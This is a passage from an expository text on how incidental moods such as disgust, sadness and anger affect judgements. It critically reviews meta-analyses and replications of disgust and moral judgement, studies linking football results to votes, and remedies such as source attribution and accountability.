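With groups of 15 and 21, only an observed d of about 0.7 or more would have been significant. Any significant result would therefore have exaggerated a modest effect, as in the telephone experiment on weather.

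### Fifty studies

Landy and Goodwin searched for every experiment that had induced unrelated disgust before or during a moral judgement, and asked researchers for their unpublished results. They found 50 studies, 31 published and 19 unpublished, that tested whether disgust made judgements harsher. On average, it made them harsher by 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19), and explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements.

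An experiment needs about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The studies averaged about 100 participants each, and an experiment with two groups of 50 would have less than a 10% chance of detecting it.

The average effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but publication bias would also produce it. Most of the unpublished studies had succeeded in making people feel disgusted, so weak disgust inductions don't explain their results.

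### Correcting for missing studies

Landy and Goodwin also estimated what the published studies would have shown if none were missing. Small studies' estimates tend to be further from the true effect than large studies' estimates, but they should be too high as often as too low. On a graph with effect size along the bottom and precision up the side, the results should therefore form a symmetrical funnel, wide at the bottom and narrow at the top. If small studies with low estimates have gone unpublished, the bottom left corner of the funnel will be empty.

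They used trim-and-fill, which sets aside the small studies with the largest effects until the rest look balanced, then finds the centre of those that remain. It then puts the small studies back and, for each one, adds an invented study equally far below the centre. Suppose three large studies find effects of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and two small ones find 0.6 and 0.7. If each large study counts four times as much as a small one, the average is 0.18. The large studies are centred on 0.1, so the invented studies have effects of −0.4 and −0.5, and including them lowers the average to 0.10.

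The method added ten hypothetical studies to the 31 published ones, and the average effect fell from 0.17 to −0.01. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.10, so a very small effect is still possible.

This kind of correction can be too large. The funnel may be lopsided because small studies really do have larger effects. Giving people bitter drinks one at a time takes longer than having them write about something disgusting, so the experiments with the strongest inductions may also be the smallest. Trim-and-fill would treat their results as a sign of missing studies and cancel out a real effect.

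Trim-and-fill can also leave the estimate too high, as Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson pointed out in 2014. The method assumes that the missing studies are those with the lowest estimates, but journals mainly select for statistical significance. Landy and Goodwin used a version that usually adds more studies, partly to reduce this problem, so the corrected figure depends to some extent on their choice of version. Reassuringly, the real unpublished studies had an average of 0.03, which supports much the same conclusion as the studies that trim-and-fill added.

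### Taste, bodily sensitivity and awareness

Schnall and colleagues replied in 2015. Ghelfi and colleagues report their argument that tastes are an especially powerful source of disgust, and that the effect is stronger in people who are sensitive to their bodies and in people who don't notice the link between the disgust and the judgement. If so, an average over all kinds of disgust and people could hide a real effect.

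The meta-analysis itself gave some support to the argument about taste. Counting one result per study, the average effect was 0.50 for tastes and smells, 0.15 for things people saw and 0.08 for things they imagined. Landy and Goodwin accepted that tastes and smells seemed to have a stronger effect, but said the reasons were unclear. They could not analyse bodily sensitivity because too few studies had measured it.

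They were more sceptical of the idea that people discount disgust when they are aware of its source. Someone who has just swallowed a horrible drink knows why she feels disgusted, yet the bitter drink had produced one of the largest effects. They also objected to Schnall and colleagues' suggestion, in 2008, that a pilot study in which people put their arms into a gooey substance had failed because the disgust was so obvious that people discounted it. That may be true, but unless researchers specify in advance how much disgust is too much, they can explain away any failure like this.

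Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, tested two samples with 1,412 people in total. Disgust did not make judgements harsher, regardless of how sensitive people were to their bodily states.

A related finding had already failed to replicate. In 2008 Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported that feeling clean made people more lenient, with effects of −0.60 and −0.85 in samples of 40 and 43. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both experiments with 208 and 126 people and found effects of −0.01 and 0.01.

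### The bitter drink again

Much of the evidence that taste affects moral judgement came from an experiment by Eskine and colleagues with 54 participants. Ghelfi and colleagues therefore combined 11 replications from eight universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants in total. Each laboratory registered its plans before collecting data, and the analysis included results whether or not they were significant, so there was no need to estimate the results of missing studies.

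People rated the bitters 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 2.0 for the punch and 1.4 for the water. But the bitters hardly affected their moral judgements.

| Drink | Average wrongness (0–100) | Bitters compared with this drink, original d | Bitters compared with this drink, replication d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitters | 70.7 | – | – |
| Water | 68.9 | 1.09 | about 0.10 |
| Punch | 71.3 | 1.22 | about −0.05 |

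The replication's test statistics imply 95% intervals of about −0.06 to 0.26 for the comparison with water and −0.19 to 0.09 for the comparison with punch. The estimate for water is close to Landy and Goodwin's 0.11, but punch is the better comparison because, like the bitters, it has a flavour. People who drank the pleasant punch judged at least as harshly as those who drank the revolting bitters, so if the bitters had any effect, disgust probably didn't cause it.

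Ghelfi and colleagues also report a regression in which people who drank bitters judged significantly more harshly than those who drank water, but this test compares water with the average of all three drinks because of how they coded the drinks. The same model implies a direct difference between bitters and water of about 2.3 points out of 100, which probably falls just short of significance.

People's ratings of the six acts were not closely related to one another, and noisy ratings make any effect look smaller. Correcting for this noise would raise the 0.10 only to about 0.14. The replication provides weaker evidence about conservatives, because its main analysis included only 142 of them, but they judged more leniently after bitters than after punch.

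One result that seems to support the argument about awareness doesn't fit it well. Among people who had no idea what the study was about, those who drank bitters gave an average rating of 72.4 and those who drank water 67.9. Among people who had at least partly guessed, the averages were 70.4 and 74.0. If awareness leads people to discount their disgust, the ratings should differ mainly among those who drank bitters, but they differed more among those who drank water, who had no disgust to discount. Also, among people who had no idea what the study was about, the average for punch was 72.2, almost the same as for bitters.

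A newer test is less informative. In *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023) repeated a Japanese experiment in which writing about something disgusting had made judgements much harsher (d = 0.88). Their replication, with 498 people online, found effects on judgement between −0.05 and 0.03. But the participants who wrote about something disgusting did not report more disgust than the others, so the experiment may not have tested the effect of disgust.

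### Many positive results and hardly any effect

Schnall's laboratory says on its University of Cambridge web page, *Emotions and Morality*, that other researchers have replicated and extended the finding. They have, but often only for some people or some acts. Various researchers have reported the effect only in people with poor control of their attention, only in those who score low on mindfulness, only in those who are bad at telling their own emotions apart, or only for "purity" offences, such as incest. Each restriction is plausible, but would be more convincing if researchers kept finding the same one. Across all the studies, Landy and Goodwin found that the effect was no different for purity offences.

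A researcher who would accept any of several such patterns has several chances of finding one. With five independent tests and no real effect, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If journals then prefer positive results, many supporting studies can build up even if nobody cheats.

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge others more harshly, but disgust need not be the cause. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found an average correlation of 0.23 between the two in data from 72,443 people. Landy and Goodwin suggest that people who judge harshly may pay more attention to others' poor hygiene and so feel disgusted more often, or that conservative politics may be associated with both traits.

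The early experiments on mood are open to the same doubts. Johnson and Tversky's first experiment and Schwarz and Clore's experiment in the odd room were about as small as the bitter-drink study, and they too had a plausible mechanism and many later studies supporting them. Their findings could still be right, and the fact that disgust has little effect on moral judgement doesn't mean that sadness has little effect on estimates of risk. But more small studies that agree with them would add much less evidence than one large preregistered study.

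A defender of mood effects could also argue that moral offences are a poor test of them, because most people already have a clear reaction to a politician who takes bribes. The best-known evidence that disgust affects judgements of neutral acts comes from a 2005 experiment in which Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word. In one story, a student representative called Dan chooses discussion topics that will interest both students and professors. People rated his behaviour 2.7 out of 100 for wrongness when the story didn't contain the word and 14 when it did, and one wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something". As May points out, 14 is still close to "not at all morally wrong".

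Landy and Goodwin found a higher average effect for neutral acts (0.21) than for wrong ones, but the average for neutral acts came from only 13 studies. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two later experiments, with 87 and 510 people. The larger one included both neutral and wrong acts, and disgust did not make people judge either kind more harshly.

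## Football results and votes for politicians

Most of the judgements described so far had no consequences for the people making them. People who rated a bribe-taking politician after a bitter drink, for example, could not vote him out of office, and the experimenter had both caused the feeling and asked the question. Elections allow a more natural test. Americans vote on a Tuesday in early November, during the college football season, and many of them have just seen the local university's team win or lose. The result makes fans happy or miserable but is no evidence about how well anyone has governed. If incumbents (the party already in office) do better after wins, voters have probably let their feelings about football affect their votes.

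Political scientists had reported that voters punish incumbents for droughts, shark attacks and oil price changes. But a government can prepare for a drought or help its victims, so voters who punish it may be judging its response. Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010) chose football for *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance* because nobody expects the government to do anything about a lost game.

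Healy and colleagues assume that people who feel good prefer to keep things as they are, which favours whoever is in office. Their hypothesis needs this assumption because a good mood should make the challenger look better too, and if it helps both candidates equally, it won't change the vote. The assumption is plausible, but it goes beyond mood-congruent judgement.

### Sixty-two teams and four decades of elections

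Healy and colleagues matched the results of 62 major college teams with the votes for president, senator and governor in each team's home county from 1964 to 2006. The table gives estimates from their longer working paper, *Do Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Decisions?* The paper compares each county with its own average over the years and allows for differences between years, so a county that always has a good team and always favours incumbents can't produce the effect.

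| Game | Incumbent's gain from a win (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Last weekend before the election | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| One weekend earlier | 1.18 | 0.57 |
| Both of these games, per win | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Both games, per win above the number expected | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| Two weeks before the election | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| One week after the election | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Two weeks after the election | −0.04 | 0.53 |

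The headline figure of 1.61 points is adjusted for betting odds. A team might be unusually good in a year when its county is also unusually content, but the odds already reflect how good the team is, so the difference between its actual and expected wins is mostly luck. For example, a team that bookmakers favour by 20 points has about a 92.5% chance of winning, so a win counts as 0.075 more wins than expected and a loss as 0.925 fewer.

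The adjustment is a good way to rule out differences between strong and weak teams. It provides less support for another claim in the working paper, that voters respond specifically to surprises. If they did, a win that everyone expected should hardly matter. In a model with both actual and expected wins, the coefficient on expected wins should then be near −1.6, cancelling most of the gain from an actual win. The estimate was −0.16, but its standard error was 1.37, so voters could be responding only to surprises or equally to all wins. The rise from 1.10 to 1.61 doesn't show that surprises matter more either, because the second figure comes from about half as many results, as the odds go back only to 1985.

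Games played after the election can't have influenced anybody's vote, so they serve as a placebo test. The estimates for these games were close to zero, as expected. But the 95% interval for the first game after the election runs from about −0.9 to 1.1 points, which includes the estimate for the last game before the election. Healy and colleagues also found no clear effect of games two weeks before the election, and suggest that the feeling had faded by election day. That may be right, but an effect of those games would presumably have counted as support for the hypothesis too.

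The effect was larger where football seemed to matter more. In the counties of the 20 teams with the biggest crowds, the incumbent gained about 2.4 points per win, compared with 0.6 elsewhere. Turnout did not change, so the wins would have had to change who people voted for.

A gain of 1.61 points is a large effect for a football game, because few voters are still undecided so close to an election. The working paper cites a survey in which 15.2% of voters said they had decided in the last two weeks of the 2004 campaign. If no one else could be influenced, about one in ten of these late deciders would have to vote differently after a win than after a loss. If only a third of them cared about the team, and the game influenced only those fans, nearly one in three of the fans would have to do so. These fractions are rough, because people may misremember when they decided.

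Malhotra said in Stanford GSB's *Neil Malhotra* (2010) that the gain could tip a close election. But the gain applied to a team's home county, so the effect on a whole election would be much smaller. According to the political science site Good Authority, one game would change a state's result by at most 0.2%.

### A basketball tournament and a reminder of the scores

County results don't show who the fans were or how they felt. In spring 2009, Healy and colleagues therefore surveyed 3,064 people who lived near one of the last 16 teams in the national college basketball tournament. They asked people which team was their favourite and whether they approved of the way Barack Obama was doing his job. The approval question also avoids the problem with challengers, because people judged one politician rather than choosing between two.

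According to the published figures in *Sports results can affect election results* (Yong, 2010), approval of Obama rose by 2.3 percentage points for each win beyond what the bookmakers expected. The rise was 5 points among people who followed the tournament closely and 1.1 among the rest. The games also changed how happy people said they were, so this study, unlike the county analysis, has some direct evidence about mood.

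In an experiment on source attribution within the survey, the researchers gave about half the participants a detailed account of the recent scores before asking about Obama. In this group, the games' results had no effect on approval of him. Malhotra's explanation is that the reminder made people notice that their feelings about the team were separate from their feelings about the president. The reminder is much like the telephone interviewer's question to students about the weather. Mood-congruent recall does not easily explain this finding, since reading about a win should bring more happy thoughts to mind.

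The experiment is not decisive, because 3,064 people is a small sample for comparing the effect of wins between two groups. The working paper, which does not mention the experiment, estimated that an unexpected win raised approval by 1.6 points (p = 0.084), which implies a standard error of about 0.9. The difference between the effects in two halves of the same sample would have a standard error about twice as large. If wins raised approval by 2.3 points among people who had not read the scores and by nothing among those who had, the difference would be only about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The estimate also rose from 1.6 points to 2.3 between versions of the paper, which suggests that it depended on how the researchers analysed the answers.

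### Predictions that failed

The political scientists Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes (2015) thought the apparent effect of football on votes was a fluke. They accepted the research design and did not suggest that anything other than football had biased the estimates, but argued that a good design can still produce a false positive by chance. Replicating the study with new elections would have taken decades, so they used records from 1960 to 2012 to test other predictions that should hold if football really affected votes.

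Fowler and Montagnes's best test used elections in which different parties held different offices. For example, a county might vote on a Republican governor and a Democratic senator on the same day. After a football win, happy fans should favour both incumbents, so a researcher can compare the two races and ignore everything else about the county that year. These comparisons showed no effect of football. A possible objection is that voters may not know which party holds which office, and people who vote for the same party in every race can't favour both incumbents.

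They also found no effect of games in the professional National Football League. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because in a 2008 poll that Healy and colleagues cite, 30% of Americans called professional football their favourite sport and only 12% named college football. The effect of college games was, if anything, weaker where people cared more about them, as measured by Facebook "likes", according to the Associated Press (2015). Healy and colleagues had found the opposite when they measured enthusiasm by attendance, so the result depends on the measure used.

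Two other failed predictions matter less. The effect was just as strong when the incumbent was not standing again, but voters content with the status quo might favour the governing party whoever its candidate is. It was also as strong elsewhere in the state as in the team's home county, but large state universities have fans all over the state.

In their reply, *Determining false positives requires considering the totality of evidence*, Healy and colleagues complained that the critique ignored both the basketball survey and the analysis with betting odds. They argued that chance could explain the effect only if teams had been lucky before elections year after year, which is very unlikely.

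That argument is wrong about how a false positive arises. Lucky wins can produce one if they happened, slightly more often than not, in places and years where the incumbent was going to do well anyway, even if no team was unusually lucky. Using the odds removes the influence of team strength but can't prevent this kind of coincidence. The survey is better evidence because it used different people and another sport, though its main result was also not far from what chance might produce.

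Healy and colleagues also objected that the extra tests assumed voters were more capable than research suggests. Malhotra told the Associated Press that the effect "is not something that happens all the time, in every circumstance". That may well be true, but if nobody specifies in advance the circumstances in which football should matter, failed predictions can hardly count against the hypothesis.

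### Old elections and new ones

Malhotra and Mo later worked with Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber to repeat three studies of irrelevant events, one of them on football, and registered their plans in advance. The football analysis covered elections from 1980 to 2016, with betting odds on games for the whole period. The estimates were weaker than the originals, but most were in the same direction, and the researchers concluded that the evidence broadly supported an effect.

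In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, a summary for the *Journal of Politics* blog, Fowler and Montagnes object that most of these elections were already in the original study. If the first result was a fluke, the retest included the same fluke. The period contains 19 national election years, 14 of them before 2008. Suppose wins appeared to add 1.6 points in those 14 elections and nothing in the five new ones. If each year counts equally, the average is still about 1.2 points, even though the new elections provide no support.

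Fowler and Montagnes therefore analysed the new years separately and found that most of the estimates were in the opposite direction to the original result. They also simulated what the retest should find if the original result was a false positive, and what it should find if the effect was real and as large as first estimated. The retest's actual results were typical of a false positive and much too weak for an effect of that size.

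The two sides also disagree about which data are new. Graham and colleagues count 1980 to 1984 as new because the original analysis had no betting odds for those years. Fowler and Montagnes reply that the games and votes were already in the original data, so any coincidence in them would affect the estimate with or without the odds. They add that Graham and colleagues described those years as "in-sample" in their registered plan. Fowler and Montagnes seem right on this point.

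In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023), Graham and colleagues concede that the evidence is weaker than earlier research suggested, but say their critics, Fowler and Montagnes, overstate the case. They think the critics ran too many tests and gave some too much weight, instead of concentrating on those that theory makes most important. The choice of tests matters because no single estimate from the new years could settle the question. If each election is about as informative as those in the original analysis that used betting odds, five elections give a standard error of about 0.9 points, so even a true effect of 1.6 points would be statistically significant less than half the time. Fowler and Montagnes could reject an effect of the original size only by combining many tests.

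### Students, soccer and mayors

A panel study, which questions the same people more than once, can measure feelings more directly. Ethan Busby, James Druckman and Adam Fredendall (2017) used one and reported that the outcome of a college football championship game affected students' approval of the president. However, when Busby and Druckman studied a 2016 game, they found an effect only among supporters of the losing team.

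Kikuta and Ono (2024), in *Global Evidence for the Relevance of Irrelevant Events*, studied the question in more than 100 countries. They combined an international opinion poll with the results of World Cup and other major international soccer games from 2008 to 2023, and used betting odds to separate luck from skill. Because the interview dates were unrelated to the games, they could compare people questioned at different times around the same match. Lucky victories raised approval of the national leader by 7 percentage points, but unlucky defeats did not lower it.

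Seven points is a large effect, and the evidence that it isn't due to chance is weaker than it appears. Kikuta and Ono repeated the analysis with 2,688 combinations of samples, measures and methods, which shows that the result does not depend on one arbitrary choice. But all the combinations use the same games and interviews, so a coincidence in the data could appear in most of them.

Even if the effect is real, mood may not explain it. If mood were the cause, a victory should improve people's opinions of politicians in general, including the local mayor. Kikuta and Ono found that victories improved opinions of the national leader's performance but not of the mayor's. They conclude that people treat the national team's success as a sign, though a poor one, of how well the country is led. Leaders encourage this, as President Alassane Ouattara did when Ivory Coast won the Africa Cup of Nations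 in 2015 and he joined the victory parade wearing a player's gold medal.

The studies also disagree about whether wins, losses or both matter. In the American county data, two losses hurt incumbents about as much as two wins helped them. Kikuta and Ono found that only victories had an effect, while Kikuta and Uesugi had earlier found that defeats in European professional soccer reduced support for incumbents in Africa. Psychologists have an explanation for each pattern. People like to associate themselves with winners and distance themselves from losers, which makes victories matter more, but they also react more strongly to bad events than to good ones. Together, these two principles could explain almost any result except no effect.

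Some studies found almost no effect. The Olympic Games did not affect approval of the government in Finland. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, matched sports results with Irish general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019, and found little evidence that the results affected the elections. Müller, in *Sport and politics do mix, but match results don't swing elections*, suggests that Irish voters often meet their politicians and so may not need to rely on their mood. That fits the idea that people use feelings when they know little else, but evidence from one country can't show that personal contact is the reason.

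### Reading a mood from a vote

The county data use football results as a proxy for mood, which nobody measured, just as the surveys of life satisfaction used the weather. If football results don't affect votes, this may just be because a game on Saturday no longer affects many people's moods on Tuesday. If they do, the cause might be mood, local pride or a belief that a winning team reflects well on whoever is in charge. Judgements of someone who could not plausibly share the credit, like the mayor, help to separate these explanations. Asking people how they feel also helps, though the question might make them discount the feeling.

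Researchers also have many irrelevant events to choose from. Besides sport, they have studied UFO sightings, wind, sunshine and a Christmas lottery. With so many to test, chance alone will make some look influential, and those results are the easiest to publish. The study of shark attacks, which became a standard example of irrational voting, reported a p-value of about 0.01. According to Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*, a more appropriate value is about 0.32.

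The statistician Andrew Gelman adds a theoretical objection in *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022). If football, shark attacks and many similar things all had large effects, those effects would mask one another and be hard to detect. Suppose a hundred unrelated events each randomly add or subtract 0.8 points, as football would if the gap between winning and losing were 1.6 points. Together they would shift a county's vote with a standard deviation of 8 points. Anyone who believes in the football effect needs to explain why football is special or accept that elections are very erratic.

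Gelman does not think the effect is exactly zero, and Fowler agreed with him in a comment. A championship game might well change some votes in some years. But these effects are probably small on average and vary from place to place, and election records are a poor way to find them. If a win added half a percentage point to the vote, researchers would need about 250 years of elections to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the precision of the original analysis with betting odds.

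## What removes the effect

Sad students who could blame an odd room for their mood were almost as satisfied with their lives as the control group, and basketball scores did not seem to affect approval of Obama among fans who had just read them. In both cases, researchers drew people's attention to a possible source of their feelings. Other researchers have made people justify their judgements, or compared people who understand their feelings well with people who don't. In all these experiments, if the effect of a mood is small to begin with, a small experiment may fail to find it after a remedy just by chance.

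### What a correction needs

In *Mental contamination and mental correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argue that people can free a judgement from an unwanted influence only if they notice the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and are able to adjust their answer.

The woman who has heard about her friend's illness could fail at any of these points when she estimates the chance of a flood. She may not notice that she feels low. She may notice but not care, because nothing depends on what she tells an interviewer. She may care but not know whether her mood has added two percentage points to her estimate or twenty. Even if she knew, she might picture the flooded cellar so vividly that a lower figure felt wrong.

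Warnings about bias have had mixed results, perhaps because they usually help people notice an influence but not judge how large it is. In Wilson and Brekke's summary of the research, quoted on the economics site Econlib (2010), awareness removed the bias in some studies, but people adjusted too little in others.

People need to know the size of the influence only if they keep their first answer and subtract something from it. If the woman puts her first answer aside and works out a new one from the flood maps, it doesn't matter how much her mood had changed the old one.

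### Loudspeakers and a pill

The remedy psychologists have tested most often is source attribution, or making people aware of what caused their feeling. In *Mood, Awareness, and Product Evaluation*, Gorn, Goldberg and Basu (1993) asked people to rate the stereo speakers on which they had just heard music. The music put some people in a good mood and others in a bad one, and the researchers made some more aware than others that the music was the source of their mood. Among those who were less aware, people in a good mood rated the speakers more highly than people in a bad mood, but there was no such difference among those who were more aware.

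Some of the details don't fit the theory well, though. Gorn and colleagues found that only people in a good mood seemed to correct their ratings, and concluded that a bad mood may limit people's ability to do so. In Schwarz and Clore's 1983 experiments, attribution made a difference only to people in bad moods. Schwarz's explanations for that result were that bad moods need explaining and that they make people think analytically. Both suggest that the people in a bad mood should have been the ones to correct their ratings in the study by Gorn and colleagues.

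The experiment also had no neutral group, which makes the result for the good mood hard to interpret, because the gap between a good and a bad mood can vanish while both groups' judgements are still biased. Suppose that the speakers were rated 6 out of 10 on average by happy people and 4 by unhappy people, and that awareness closed the gap by lowering the happy people's average to 4. If people in a neutral mood would have rated the speakers 5, the happy people overcorrected, and both groups ended up rating the speakers too harshly. If people in a neutral mood would have rated them 4, the bad mood had no effect, and the unhappy people had nothing to correct.

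People can also discount a relevant feeling if they attribute it to the wrong source. Schwarz describes a 1985 experiment he ran with Servay and Kumpf, in which people took a pill and then received a frightening message. The message did not affect the attitudes of people who attributed their fear to the pill's supposed side effects, but it had more effect than usual on people who expected the pill to calm them. The message had caused the fear, so the people who blamed the pill were mistaking their reaction to the target (T in the earlier formula) for a feeling from elsewhere (M).

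Using attribution as a remedy may also lead people to dismiss feelings they should heed. For example, telling a nervous patient that hospitals make everyone anxious may stop her anxiety from biasing her view of an operation, but it may also lead her to ignore a justified worry about the surgeon.

### A mood that attaches to one dessert

People often judge several things in a row, and they may attribute their mood to one of them without being prompted by an experimenter. Qiu and Yeung (2008), in *Mood and Comparative Judgment*, proposed that a mood affects the judgement of the first thing a person evaluates. Someone in a good mood takes it as a response to that first thing, then discounts it when evaluating the rest.

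Qiu and Yeung tested this with students in Singapore, who spent about 20 minutes describing a happy or unhappy event from their lives and then looked at photographs of desserts for five seconds each. In one experiment, the desserts all had the same flavour and differed only in appearance. Qiu and Yeung expected these students to judge each dessert on sight, starting with the first. In another experiment, the desserts had different flavours, which students learned only as they opened each folder. Qiu and Yeung expected these students to wait until they had seen every dessert and then evaluate the last one first. The table shows how many students chose the dessert they were expected to evaluate first.

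| Desserts | Students | Evaluated first | Chosen by happy students | Chosen by unhappy students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, same flavour | 131 | First one shown | 49% | 26% |
| Two, same flavour | 55 | First one shown | 69% | 38% |
| Three, different flavours | 100 | Last one shown | 48% | 26% |

The ratings followed the same pattern. In the experiment with 131 students, happy students rated the first dessert 4.32 and unhappy students rated it 3.55, but both groups' ratings averaged 4.04 across all three desserts. Anyone who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that mood made no difference.

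Students gave these ratings after choosing, so they may have rated a dessert more highly because they had picked it. To address this objection, Qiu and Yeung's fourth experiment presented 67 students with two desserts in what looked like a test of memory for pictures. The students then had to rate the second dessert, which they had not expected, followed by the first, and only afterwards say which they preferred. Happy students rated the second dessert 6.38 and unhappy students 4.93, while the ratings of the first did not differ significantly.

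Qiu and Yeung designed the memory test because an earlier attempt had partly failed. In the third experiment, they had asked some students not to judge either dessert until they had seen both. Mood should then have affected ratings of the second dessert, but the averages were almost identical (6.61 and 6.57). Qiu and Yeung suspected that the instruction had made students think about judging the first dessert before seeing the second, much as trying not to think of something can bring it to mind. This explanation is reasonable, but they thought of it after seeing the result. They also describe their effects as quite modest, and most of the significant differences in ratings have p-values only a little below .05.

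The researchers also did not ask students what they thought had caused their moods, so discounting is an inference from the ratings, and it may not be quite right. If students had simply ignored their moods when rating the later desserts, happy students should have rated these higher than unhappy students did about as often as lower. In ten of eleven comparisons across the experiments, happy students rated them slightly lower. None of the differences is significant alone, and some come from the same people, but together they suggest that students corrected a little too much for their moods, or that the later desserts seemed worse compared with the first.

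The proposal that a mood affects only the first thing a person judges is hard to reconcile with Johnson and Tversky's results. A sad newspaper story should then have raised only the first of the 17 estimates, but it seemed to raise nearly all of them. Perhaps people find it believable that an attractive dessert caused their good mood, but not that a question about strokes caused their low one. If so, they would keep relying on a mood until they came across something that could plausibly have caused it. The weather experiment has been defended on the grounds that long surveys give people a chance to attribute their mood to an earlier question. This explanation would limit that defence, because most survey questions are no more likely to explain a mood than a question about strokes.

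### Hurry, attention and delay

In 1998 Matthias Siemer and Rainer Reisenzein found that mood had a stronger effect on people's evaluations when they were under time pressure or had a competing task. Making an irrelevant cause of the mood more noticeable disrupted the effect, as it had in 1983. All of these results appeared only when the mood itself was noticeable to participants.

Attending to a mood can either create the bias or remove it. According to Siemer and Reisenzein, someone who barely notices her gloom can't use it as evidence. If she notices it but doesn't ask what caused it, she may treat it as a response to whatever she is judging. If she also identifies the cause, she can discount it. This may be why the mood effect disappeared when participants in Keltner, Locke and Audrain's study named specific emotions. By contrast, someone who only rates her mood from 1 to 7 has noticed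 it but hasn't had to explain it.

Siemer and Reisenzein took their results as evidence that people, at least sometimes, use their moods through a controlled inference rather than through memories that the mood automatically brings to mind. In Schwarz's interpretation, people rely on their feelings by default, and time pressure takes away the chance to question them. This explains more easily why the mood had a stronger effect on distracted people, since distraction should impair any controlled inference. The effect of time pressure is also evidence against mood-congruent recall in this case, because people in a hurry have less time to search their memories.

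Waiting helps because moods fade. Qiu and Yeung describe a 1987 study by Thomas Srull in which people received information about a product while in a good or bad mood. Their mood affected their judgements if they evaluated the product straight away, but not if they did so after the mood had worn off. This suggests that people can read about something in a bad mood without biasing their judgement of it, provided they wait until the mood has passed to form one. That may be difficult, because someone reading a job application, for example, has usually formed an opinion by the time they finish.

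### Guessing how much to subtract

Schwarz expects people to overcorrect mainly when they have to guess how far to adjust. People who have other information can use it instead. The students in the odd room could do this because they knew a great deal about their own lives.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that people turn to other information. In a 1991 study by Schwarz and colleagues, people recalled either many or few examples of their own assertive behaviour. Recalling many was difficult, and those who did so concluded that they were not very assertive. But when people could blame the difficulty on background music, those who had recalled many examples considered themselves more assertive than those who had recalled few. They had stopped relying on the feeling of difficulty and were using the examples instead. A sense of difficulty is not a mood, but discounting is supposed to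 work the same way for both.

Schwarz illustrates overcorrection with an interviewer who is in a miserable mood from something that happened before a job candidate arrived. The interviewer can't tell how much of the bad feeling is a response to the candidate. Suppose the total is −3, with −2 from the earlier event and −1 from the candidate, who keeps interrupting. If the interviewer attributes all of it to the earlier event, they will rate the candidate too highly, because they have also discounted their genuine reaction to the interruptions. They make this error without estimating how much of the feeling came from each source.

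In a 1996 study, Victor Ottati and Linda Isbell put people in good or bad moods while they learned about a political candidate, and later asked them to evaluate the candidate. People who knew little about politics were more favourable if they had been in a good mood, but people who knew a lot were more favourable if they had been in a bad mood.

Schwarz cites this experiment as an example of overcorrection, and elsewhere as evidence that people with more expertise rely less on their feelings. The combination is awkward for his account, because experts should have the most other information and so the least need to guess. One explanation is that correcting a judgement takes effort. Experts take in political information easily and have attention to spare, so they can adjust for their mood, though not accurately. Novices may not have corrected at all. Another explanation is that knowing a lot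 about politics helps little in judging an unfamiliar candidate. Since the experimenters could not assign expertise at random, experts and novices may also have differed in how much they cared about being fair.

Taking something off an estimate to allow for a mood that raised it helps only if the correction is less than twice the size of the bias. A larger correction overshoots by more than the original error. If gloom raises an otherwise accurate estimate of the chance of a flood by 4 percentage points, taking off 3 leaves it 1 point too high, but taking off 10 leaves it 6 points too low, which is worse than making no correction.

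This makes it risky to learn about mood effects from their most famous demonstrations. Someone who believed that rain lowers life satisfaction by 1.7 points out of 10 would add about that much to her answer on a wet day. Judging by the later surveys, nearly all of that adjustment would be error.

### Having to give reasons

Accountability, in this research, means expecting to have to justify a judgement to someone else. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) made some people angry with a video of a boy being bullied and showed others a neutral video. In what looked like a separate study, everyone then read about fictitious injury cases, decided how responsible the defendants were and set their punishment. Some people were anonymous, while others expected to have to explain their decisions.

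Anger made people use fewer of the facts in each case, and the angrier they said they were, the more they blamed and punished the defendants. People who were held accountable, meaning they expected to explain themselves, used more of the facts, and their anger influenced their decisions less. The pattern held across four cases that differed in the kind of harm and in whether the defendant had meant to cause it, so it probably did not depend on the odd wording of one story. However, all four cases belonged to a single experiment, so they are not independent replications.

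Accountability doesn't tell people where a feeling came from, so it probably lowers w in the formula instead of removing M. It should therefore weaken people's relevant reactions to the defendant too. But it doesn't require anybody to notice the bias or guess its size. An employer could ask everyone for written reasons without knowing who had quarrelled with a spouse that morning. *How Anger Poisons Decision Making* (Lerner and Shonk, 2010) mentions such quarrels as an everyday cause of anger at work.

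The likely danger is that people will say whatever their audience wants to hear. An angry judge who knows that her listener favours harsh sentences can satisfy him by passing one, and her anger will bring to mind reasons for it.

In 1999, the same three psychologists also found that anger about a serious crime affected people's judgements of unrelated acts only if the criminal had gone unpunished. When the criminal had received a suitable punishment, people were just as angry, but their anger had no such effect. A simple version of feelings-as-information does not easily explain this result, because it implies that equal anger should have equal influence. The result fits better with the idea that angry people want to see somebody punished, and that a just sentence can satisfy this wish while the anger remains. Mood repair is a somewhat similar explanation for some effects of sadness, since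 it also relies on what people want.

### Skill with emotions

Some people are better than others at working out what made them feel as they do. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté (2013) predicted that incidental anxiety would have less effect on these people's willingness to take risks.

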